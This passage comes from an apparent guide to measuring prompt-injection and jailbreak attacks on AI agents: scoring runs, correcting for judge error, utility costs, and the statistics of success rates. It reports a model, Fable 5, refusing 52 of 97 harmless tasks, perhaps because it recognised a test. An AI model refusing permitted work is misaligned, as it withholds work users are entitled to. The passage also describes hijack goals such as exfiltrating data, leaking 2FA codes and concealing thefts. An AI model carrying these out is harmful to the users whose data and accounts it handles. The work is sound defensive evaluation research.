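The strength of the attacking model also matters. He and colleagues ran an evolutionary search with a 4-billion-parameter attacker against a version of Meta SecAlign and succeeded on 12.5% of pairs. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks against a larger version and reached a 96% success rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the target models and test cases differ and the search with the small attacker succeeded on only 17.5% of pairs even without the defence. But a low success rate from a weak attacker is little evidence of security. This also applies to PIPETTE's best results. Attacks on its hardened agents succeeded on at most 10% of pairs after about 250 attempts, but the attacker was small and had no instructions for getting around that defence.

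A weak attacker is the right choice for checking whether an update has broken something, comparing versions cheaply, and estimating losses from mass-mailed attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, and a static test measures that value. That measurement can quickly become outdated, however, because unskilled people can copy a strong attack once someone publishes it.

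For most deployment decisions, the tester should use an adaptive attacker who knows what a determined outsider could find out and has only as many attempts as the real system would allow. For example, if a firm blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the tester can apply the same limit, provided the attacker may also switch to a new address.

The worst-case attacker, with full knowledge and a very large budget, is appropriate when a single successful attack would be disastrous or irreversible. It is also appropriate when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone can then run white-box attacks for as long as they like, and the developer cannot recall or update the copies. A deployment whose model fails against this attacker may still be acceptable if its permissions limit the damage. The building firm could test this by giving the attacker control of everything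 the assistant writes and checking whether the mail server still blocks emails that send the price list outside the firm.

The test can't measure how often each kind of attacker turns up, but the tester can at least avoid choosing a budget that happens to produce a reassuring number. For the targeted attacker, this means setting the budget of 20 emails before the test begins and publishing the success rate after each one. If the rate is still rising at the twentieth email, the firm should treat the final rate as a minimum.

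## Scoring each run for harm done and work completed

After the targeted attacker's 20 emails reach the test deployment, the tester has 20 records of what the office assistant read, wrote and did. For each record, the tester must decide whether the attacker gained anything and whether the office manager's work got done. The tester must check both because the assistant can do its job perfectly and still leak the price list.

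### Harmful text and harmful actions

An attack on an agent is usually meant to cause an action, which leaves evidence outside the conversation, such as a payment in a ledger or a message on a mail server. A short program can check for that evidence, whereas attacks on chatbots are usually meant to produce text, which a person or a model has to read and judge. Checking for the evidence is also more reliable than reading the agent's reply, because an agent may claim to have sent a document when it never called the mail tool, or may send one without mentioning it.

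Sakib and colleagues explain that AgentDojo's programs use both the final state of the simulated environment and the record of tool calls. For example, if an injected instruction tells the assistant to forward the price list and then delete the sent copy, the mailbox looks normal afterwards, but the record still contains the call that sent the message.

The tester also has to decide how strict the check should be. *Render Before Reading* scores the same 130 AgentDojo cases in two ways. The strict score counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's exact goal, with the right details. The relaxed score also counts attempts, such as a call to the right tool with the wrong details. If the office assistant sends the price list to a misspelt address, the strict score counts the attack as a failure because the attacker gets nothing. But the model has still obeyed the attacker and might get the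 address right next time, so both scores are worth reporting.

Some tests count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which a successful attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no clue in the agent's final reply. Of 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A theft that the agent mentioned in its reply would count as a failed attack, so these rates may understate how often the agents did harm. Tests should report concealment separately, because a firm that notices a theft can respond to it.

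### When the task is complete and the data is gone

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator instructed two other agents, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside address. Julie received the summary, but the messaging agent also emailed it to that address. A tester who checked only whether the user's task was completed would have recorded a success.

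AgentDojo therefore scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, and *SecOPD* points out that the two outcomes aren't mutually exclusive. Two separate percentages still leave something out, as these invented results for 100 attacked runs show:

| | Attacker's goal achieved | Attacker's goal not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| User's task not completed | 3 | 17 | 20 |
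| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

If the system completed 80% of tasks and 12% of attacks succeeded, anywhere from 68 to 80 runs could have been both complete and safe. The actual number here is 71, and the tester should publish it alongside the totals.

### Partial success and severity

A yes-or-no score is the same whether one price leaks or the whole list does. The price-list scenario has five marked prices, so the tester can record how many reached the attacker. Severity is separate from completeness. Leaking all of last year's prices might cost the firm very little, while a single false bank account number could cost a customer thousands. If the tester combines the two into one score, a reader can't tell a complete but trivial leak from a partial but expensive one.

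When a test tries to elicit harmful text, an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Rando and colleagues therefore criticise the common mistake of counting every such answer as a successful attack. Suppose the library's chatbot agrees to reveal the murderer but names the wrong character. It has broken its rule, but the reader hasn't learned the ending.

StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to deal with such empty successes. It scores an answer's value to the attacker based on whether the model clearly refused and how specific and credible the answer is. This scoring is better for estimating harm than HarmBench's looser rule, which counts most clear attempts to comply as successes and is better for finding out whether safety training has failed.

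### SceneJailEval: different criteria for different harms

Credibility matters in instructions for fraud but hardly at all in a racist insult. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SceneJailEval*, therefore vary the criteria with the type of harm. Their system uses a language model, Qwen-3-235B, and works in four steps:

1. It assigns the request and response to one of 14 scenarios, such as violent crime, privacy invasion or professional advice.
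2. It selects the criteria for that scenario from a list of ten dimensions.
3. It decides whether the response is a jailbreak, using up to six of the dimensions: rejection, helpfulness, regional compliance, risk warnings, political neutrality and sexual explicitness. All the selected dimensions must indicate a violation.
4. If the response is a jailbreak, it scores the harm from 0 to 5 on up to four further dimensions: authenticity, specificity, severity and scope of impact.

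The total harm score is a weighted sum,

$$H=\sum_{d} w_{s,d}\,h(d)$$

where $h(d)$ is the score on dimension $d$ and $w_{s,d}$ is the weight of that dimension in scenario $s$.

Ten experts ranked the dimensions for each scenario using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the group roughly agrees. Jiang and colleagues then turned the rankings into weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which compares the dimensions in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9 and checks that the comparisons are consistent. For example, if severity is twice as important as specificity and four times as important as authenticity, then specificity should be twice as important as authenticity. The weights would be 4/7 for severity, 2/7 for specificity and 1/7 for authenticity.

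A weighted sum lets high scores on some dimensions make up for a low score on another, and careful weighting can't remove this drawback. With these invented weights, a detailed but unworkable recipe for a deadly poison might score 5 for severity, 5 for specificity and 0 for authenticity, giving a total of 30/7, or about 4.3 out of 5. StrongREJECT is designed to catch this kind of useless response.

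Harm scores can still reveal differences that success rates miss. Jiang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 15.1% and an average harm of 0.50 for GPT-4o, against 1.9% and 0.033 for Claude 3.5, though both models are now old. Because the averages count every failed attack as zero, dividing average harm by success rate gives the harm per successful attack, which is about 3.3 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for Claude 3.5. Attacks on GPT-4o therefore succeeded more often and also did more harm when they succeeded.

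### What the F1 scores show

Jiang and colleagues measure their judge's accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really are jailbreaks) and recall (the share of jailbreaks that the judge flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The paper reports an F1 of 0.917 on its own dataset and 0.995 on JailbreakBench, an older public benchmark. Its main results table gives 0.915 rather than 0.917 for the first, and the best rival on that dataset, an earlier judge based on GPT-4, scores 0.851.

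The dataset favours SceneJailEval because five security experts labelled the responses to its 1,308 queries using SceneJailEval's own criteria. One of these criteria is compliance with regional law, so advice on setting up a cryptocurrency exchange can be acceptable for Japan but count as a jailbreak for mainland China. A rival judge without that criterion is marked wrong on such cases. SceneJailEval's high score is good evidence that the software applies its designers' rules as the experts do, but it can't show that the rules are right.

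An F1 of 0.917 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that flagged every response as a jailbreak would score about 0.82. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 69% of the responses in the dataset are jailbreaks, so that judge would have a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1.

The paper claims a 3% lead over the best earlier method on JailbreakBench, but its own table lists an F1 of 0.98 for Llama Guard 3. The comparison uses only about 200 items, so the real gap is a handful of responses.

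Two other public datasets are more informative. SceneJailEval's F1 is 0.82 on JailJudge, just ahead of the best rival, and 0.83 on Safe-RLHF, where a judge called Beaver scores 0.91. Beaver's developers trained it on Safe-RLHF, and it scores only 0.61 to 0.65 on the other three datasets. A firm that applies any of these judges to its own material should expect results closer to those on data the judge wasn't trained on.

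### How reliable model judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the least favorable results of the recent studies of automated judges. It compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model, so a judge that works well in one test may fail in another.

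In ordinary use, where judges score a complete test, they would probably be more accurate than "coin flip" implies. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which most judges classify correctly, and left the difficult cases.

The study also describes how an attacker's persistence can inflate a success rate. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, usually counts as successful if the judge flags any one of the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. After 100 harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success is

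$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

On one model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers adjusted for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request, rather than stopping at the first, so that a person can check them.

Using several judges is a less dependable remedy. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds that judges' verdicts on individual responses are only moderately correlated, and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a person should review a case, but the verdict may still be wrong when the judges agree, so their agreement is weak evidence.

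The reliability of model judges also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A bank can't assume that a judge that reliably flags violent content will also flag bad investment advice.

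A single accuracy figure can hide the type of error a judge makes. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with people. Llama Guard agreed with them more often than a GPT-based judge did, but it also flagged many more harmless answers. The more useful form of report is a full table of errors, like the one in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech:

| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
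|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 |

In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous, and the judge marked the answer unsafe because of the topic. *SARSteer* gives the rate of missed harm as 3 in 500, but the rate should be out of the 186 unsafe answers, which makes it 1.6%. The false-alarm rate is 43 out of 314 safe answers, or 13.7%.

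Rando and colleagues describe two further problems. An attack can fool the judge as well as the target, so a successful attack may count as a failure. And a defence that uses the same judge to block bad responses will get a perfect score, because it blocks every response the judge would flag. The evaluator should therefore choose a judge that the defence does not use.

### Correcting for judge error

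If the tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the success rate with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, designed in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Let $r$ be the true attack success rate, $s$ the share of true successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate the judge reports, $q$, includes both correct and false detections:

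$$q=s\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of true successes, miscounts 5% of failures and reports a success rate of 8%. Then

$$r=\frac{0.08-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 3.5\%$$

In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag 80. About 32 would be real successes and 48 false alarms, and the judge would miss three or four other successes.

The next table shows what the same judge would report at other true rates.

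| True success rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 3.5% | 8% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 73% |

The judge's errors distort low success rates the most in relative terms, because when nearly every attack fails, there are many failures it can miscount as successes and few real successes it can miss. The error at a true rate of 80% is larger in percentage points, but most readers would draw the same conclusion from the reported 73%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge reports almost six times as many successes as there were. These errors also make good defences look less effective than they are. A defence that cuts the true rate from 20% to 1% removes 95% of successful attacks, but the reported rate falls from 22% to 5.9%, a reduction of only 73%.

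A judge with the best F1 can therefore be a poor choice for testing a well-defended system. Jiang and colleagues' published figures imply that SceneJailEval wrongly flags a little over 20% of the harmless responses in its own dataset, while the GPT-4 judge wrongly flags about 6%. If those error rates applied to a test with a true success rate of 3.5%, the measured success rate would be about 24% with SceneJailEval and about 8% with the GPT-4 judge. Both would probably be more accurate on a test with more plain refusals.

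### Limits of the correction

The correction depends on the error rates, which the tester has to estimate from a sample that people have labelled. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Of 225 pregnant participants in a study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.7 percentage points. Much of this uncertainty came from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 32 people.

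The same problem affects the 3.5% estimate. Suppose it comes from 1,000 runs, and people have checked the judge on 100 true successes and 100 failures. Lee and colleagues and Edwards and colleagues give the same formula for the 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of such studies. Here it runs from 0% to about 9%. With 1,000 checked failures instead of 100, it narrows to roughly 1% to 6%. Checking more true successes would hardly help, because so few runs succeed that the judge can miss only a few. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out whether labelling more successes or more failures would reduce the uncertainty more.

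The corrected rate can be negative. If the judge in the example reported 4%, the formula would give −1.2%. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, but a strongly negative result means the judge's error rates in the test differ from those in the labelled sample.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. In the notation used here, the judge's quality is $J=s-f$, which is 0.85 in the example. The formula divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies every error in the estimates. Comparing two models is even riskier if the tester uses the same error rates for both, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. In a study of answers to biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's.

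This could easily happen in a security test. Suppose the actual attack success rate is 3.5% for each of two models, but the second explains its refusals at length, so the judge counts 10% of the failed attacks against it as successes, compared with 5% for the first. The measured success rate for the second model would be 12.8%. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives 9.2%, which makes the second model appear more than twice as vulnerable as the first. To avoid this, the tester should label a sample of responses for each model, and for each type of attack if the budget allows.

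*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In the worked example this gives 8% × 40%, or 3.2%. The result is slightly too low because it leaves out the successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common true successes are, so a precision figure from one test shouldn't be reused in another.

### Measuring utility and false alarms

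A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% and is useless. Rando and colleagues make this point about defences in general, and it is the reason a security result needs measures of legitimate work beside it:

- Utility without attack is the share of the user's tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share that it completes when an attack is present.
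- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests or content that the system refuses or blocks.

*AutoDojo* reports a less extreme version of the system that refuses everything. The PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack against DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to 0.0%, but it also reduced utility when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, so the operator would give up a large share of the agent's useful work for protection against one attack.

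Measuring utility under attack can reveal differences between defences that measuring it without attack would miss. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 61% of users' tasks under attack on AgentDojo. Repeating the user's request raised this to 70%, probably because the reminder kept the agent on its task. A detector for injected instructions lowered it to 32%.

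The two utility figures are comparable only if they come from the same mix of tasks. AgentDojo pairs tasks with attacker goals in a way that makes some tasks count more heavily in the attacked runs than in a single pass without attacks. *Render Before Reading* therefore uses the same pairs in its harmless runs and removes only the injected text.

Utility checks can also be wrong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the injected text replaces information that the user's task requires. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has overwritten the bill's contents, so even an agent that resists the attack can't complete the task.

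Scoring errors can also make a defence look more harmful than it is. *SecOPD* describes a training method against prompt injection and examines 46 mathematics problems that the model answered correctly before the training but whose answers were marked wrong afterwards. In 12 cases, the answer was still correct and the scoring software had misread it. In another 20, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem. Only four contained a reasoning error.

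The building firm can measure false alarms with the suspicious but legitimate emails in its scenarios. The tester should score a refusal to act on such an email separately from a failure to complete the task, because the firm would fix the two problems differently.

### Multi-CaMeL: security and its cost

The job applicants' data leaked even though each of the three agents had a strong defence called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets which tools the agent may call. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. An injected instruction can affect the data but can't add a step to the program. In this multi-agent system, however, the orchestrator put text from the database into its message to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user.

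Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap with Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models, measuring both security and utility on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The table gives averages over the five models.

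| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in task success on AssetOpsBench | | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |

A firm with no defence would lose almost 25 points by adopting Multi-CaMeL. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points. The researchers describe the additional loss from Multi-CaMeL as modest, which is true of the 3.2 points between the last two columns but not of the total.

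With the defence in place, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate extends only to 0.4%. But the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.0% even without a defence, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit for that model. The design is better evidence of security, because it should keep injected text out of the instructions that any agent receives. The current software may not always enforce this, because it inherits a weakness in how CaMeL tracks where data came from. The tests also omitted the optional rules on what data may go where. Without them, an attacker might still change the contents of a legitimate message, for instance by putting a false figure in Julie's summary.

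Most of the lost utility came from having to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search result shows that it's needed, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already provides for it. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The orchestrator continued without accounting for the substitution, so even without an attack, the user would get a plausible report about the wrong machine or dates.

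Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the environment as a security test. They give its utility without CaMeL as 69.1%, or 67 tasks. The two counts add up to 119, more than the total number of tasks, so the refusals either come from a different set of runs or include tasks that also counted as complete. These figures don't show how much of Fable 5's low attack success rate without CaMeL, 1.5%, is due to recognising attacks and how much to refusing to work.

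## Calculating and comparing attack success rates

The same scored runs can produce several success rates, which may differ by a factor of ten. Suppose the building firm's tester tries 20 scenarios on the office assistant, ten times each. The attack succeeds eight times out of ten in each of two scenarios and never in the other 18.

### Three rates from the same runs

- The rate per attempt is the share of all runs that succeed, here 16 out of 200, or 8%.
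- The rate per scenario within $k$ attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Within ten attempts it is 2 out of 20, or 10%.
- The worst-scenario rate is the rate per attempt in the most vulnerable scenario, here 80%.

If scenario $i$ has $c_i$ successes in $n_i$ attempts, and $P_i(k)$ is its probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, the three rates for $N$ scenarios are

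$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i(k),\qquad \max_i\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

The success rate per attempt is the right measure for a mass mailer, who sends each firm one email. The success rate within $k$ attempts is right for a patient attacker who keeps trying, and the worst-scenario rate is right for anyone who can steer the assistant into the situation where it is most vulnerable.

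The rate per attempt changes if some scenarios get more runs than others. If the tester had run the two vulnerable scenarios 50 times each, with the same 80% success, the overall rate would have been 80 out of 280, or 29%. Averaging the success rates of the individual scenarios avoids this and still gives 8%.

Trials are also harder to count when an attacker revises each email after seeing the result of the previous one. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats such a sequence as one trial with a fixed budget. The patient attacker's 20 emails therefore count as one trial, and the tester has to repeat the whole campaign to get a second.

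Chance can easily inflate the worst-scenario rate. If 50 scenarios each have a true success rate of 2% and a tester runs each one five times, there is a 99% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which would make the reported worst rate 20% or more. Rerunning the apparent worst scenario with fresh attempts corrects this.

### From one attempt to many

Testers often measure one attempt and then calculate what a persistent attacker would achieve. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

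$$P(\text{at least one success in } k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

Applying this formula to an average rate requires two assumptions: that no attempt affects another, and that $p$ is the same in every scenario. If every scenario has $p=2\%$, then 15 attempts break

$$1-0.98^{15}\approx 26\%$$

of them. Now suppose that 5% of scenarios have $p=40\%$ and the rest can't be broken at all. The average is still 2%, but 15 attempts break only

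$$0.05\times(1-0.60^{15})\approx 5\%$$

The attacker breaks nearly all the weak scenarios early on, and the remaining attempts achieve nothing. If attempts within a scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only make the true success rate lower than the one the formula gives.

Published results show the same pattern. The table compares measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (The Decoder) reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports those for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures from VentureBeat are for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Because the tests differ, the table is not a ranking of the models.

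| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures, like the one Jain and colleagues tested, raises $p$ from one attempt to the next. To measure the risk from 15 attempts, a tester should therefore run 15 attempts, using the kind of attacker in the profile.

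### Estimating the rate from a limited number of runs

If a tester has run a scenario $n$ times independently and seen $c$ successes, there is an unbiased estimate for any smaller number of attempts $k$:

$$\hat P(k)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 60%. Putting the observed 15% into the earlier formula gives 56%, which is slightly too low. The tester calculates the estimate for each scenario and then averages the estimates across scenarios.

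The estimate can't cover more attempts than were run. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. They ran three jailbreak attacks on two models, using 159 HarmBench requests. Applying $1-(1-p)^k$ to each request's observed success rate gave predictions that were off by an average of 12.04 percentage points and nearly always too low. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. When that happens, the formula predicts a success rate of zero, even though at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

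Their alternative assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the observed successes and extrapolate:

$$R(N)\approx 1-\bigl(1-R(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $R(n)$ is the measured share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, $N$ is the larger number of attempts, and $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%. This method cut the average error to 1.66 points. Under the formula, risk grows fastest when $\alpha$ is large, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it grows fastest when $\alpha$ is small.

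The extrapolation suits jailbreaks better than attacks on the office assistant. A beta curve implies that every request will succeed with enough attempts, but if the mail server blocks outside addresses, some scenarios have a success probability of exactly zero. The extrapolation also assumes that attempts are independent.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the two judges.

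### What no successes can show

A test without a single success doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, the tester looks for the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This 95% upper bound is about 3% for 100 independent trials and about 45% for five. With more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation.

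Attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios are representative, the same attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

The upper limit depends on how it is calculated, so the tester should state the method. For no successes in 144 trials, *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives an upper limit of 2.60%, while the formula above gives 2.1%. The paper's limit is higher because it uses a Wilson interval, a standard method that allows for error in both directions.

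An upper bound of this kind applies only to the attacks tested, so a better attacker could exceed it. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If those were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

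Small samples are just as unreliable when some attacks succeed. *ChannelGuard* (2026) calculates that 30 runs leave an uncertainty of up to 18 percentage points either way, and that 2 leaks out of 30 can't be distinguished from 5. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate for one coding agent in one category, counting only cases where the agent also completed the user's task, but there were only three such cases. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

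Readers can often calculate the uncertainty in a published attack success rate even if the publisher omits it, as long as the publisher states the number of trials. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) multiplies each published percentage by the sample size to recover the approximate number of successes, then uses that number to calculate the uncertainty interval.

### Why repeats are not independent trials

The bounds above assume that trials are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. If the assistant resists a false invoice once, it will probably resist it again. Suppose a tester runs five scenarios 20 times each and no attack succeeds. For a firm that wants to know how often attacks would succeed in other scenarios, the upper bound is closer to 45% than to 3%, because the test sampled only five scenarios.

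The solution is to resample by scenario, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap. For the office assistant's 20 scenarios, the steps are:

1. Calculate the success rate in each scenario. Here two scenarios have a rate of 80% and 18 have a rate of 0%.
2. Draw 20 scenarios at random from the list, returning each one before the next draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Keep all ten runs of a scenario together.
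3. Average the rates of the 20 drawn scenarios.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times and sort the averages. The 250th and the 9,750th mark the ends of a 95% interval.

The resulting interval is 0% to 20%. Treating the 200 runs as independent would give 4% to 12%, which is far too narrow. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for this kind of resampling.

A formula known as the design effect shows how much information the repeats add. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives it as

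$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho\,(\bar n-1)$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.8, so the design effect is about 8.2, and the 200 runs are worth only about 24 independent ones.

The problem affects ordinary tests of ability too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about the same passage was three times the naive one. Miller also shows that repeating questions soon stops helping. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in one of his examples, asking every question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of it. The building firm's tester would likewise learn more from 20 new scenarios than from another 200 runs of the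 old ones.

Resampling also has limits. The lower end of 0% in the example can't be right, since two attacks worked. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the related formulas, which tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer. If no attack succeeds in any scenario, every resample gives 0%, so the interval has no width. *Cortex* warns against reading such a result as certainty. The tester should instead use the zero-success bound, with the number of scenarios as $n$.

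### The agent-hijacking study at NIST

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* examines how such choices change a result. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the study in January 2025. The researchers used AgentDojo to test agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. Because the model is now old, the changes in the attack success rates matter more than the rates themselves.

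The researchers first measured the effect of new attacks. With colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, they developed attacks specifically for this model on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which the attackers hadn't used for development.

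Using separate tasks for testing was a good precaution because it shows that the attackers hadn't merely fitted their text to particular tasks. However, CAISI doesn't report the number of trials or a confidence interval for either rate. A difference of 70 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but readers can't tell how precise the 81% is.

Next they split the results by the attacker's goal, using five goals:

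- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code
- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but some goals were far easier than others. Attempts to run the malicious program often succeeded, which could give the attacker a way into the rest of the computer. The file theft and ransom demand rarely worked but would do great damage. The average gives an unwanted but harmless email the same weight as the theft or the ransom demand.

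Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so a single-attempt test would have underestimated a persistent attacker. If every case had started with the same 57% chance, 25 independent attempts would have broken practically all of them. About a fifth resisted every attempt, so the cases must have differed widely in difficulty, and a calculation that assumed equal difficulty would have overestimated the attacker.

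### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

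They found the same error in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% for a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, both on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request under varying settings and submitted the most promising to the judge, while GCG collected only one. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

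Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a raised temperature. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on this model, with a similar number of attempts, the best reached 88% and many stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but they are still a strong reason to include a baseline of repeated plain requests whenever a test allows an attack many attempts.

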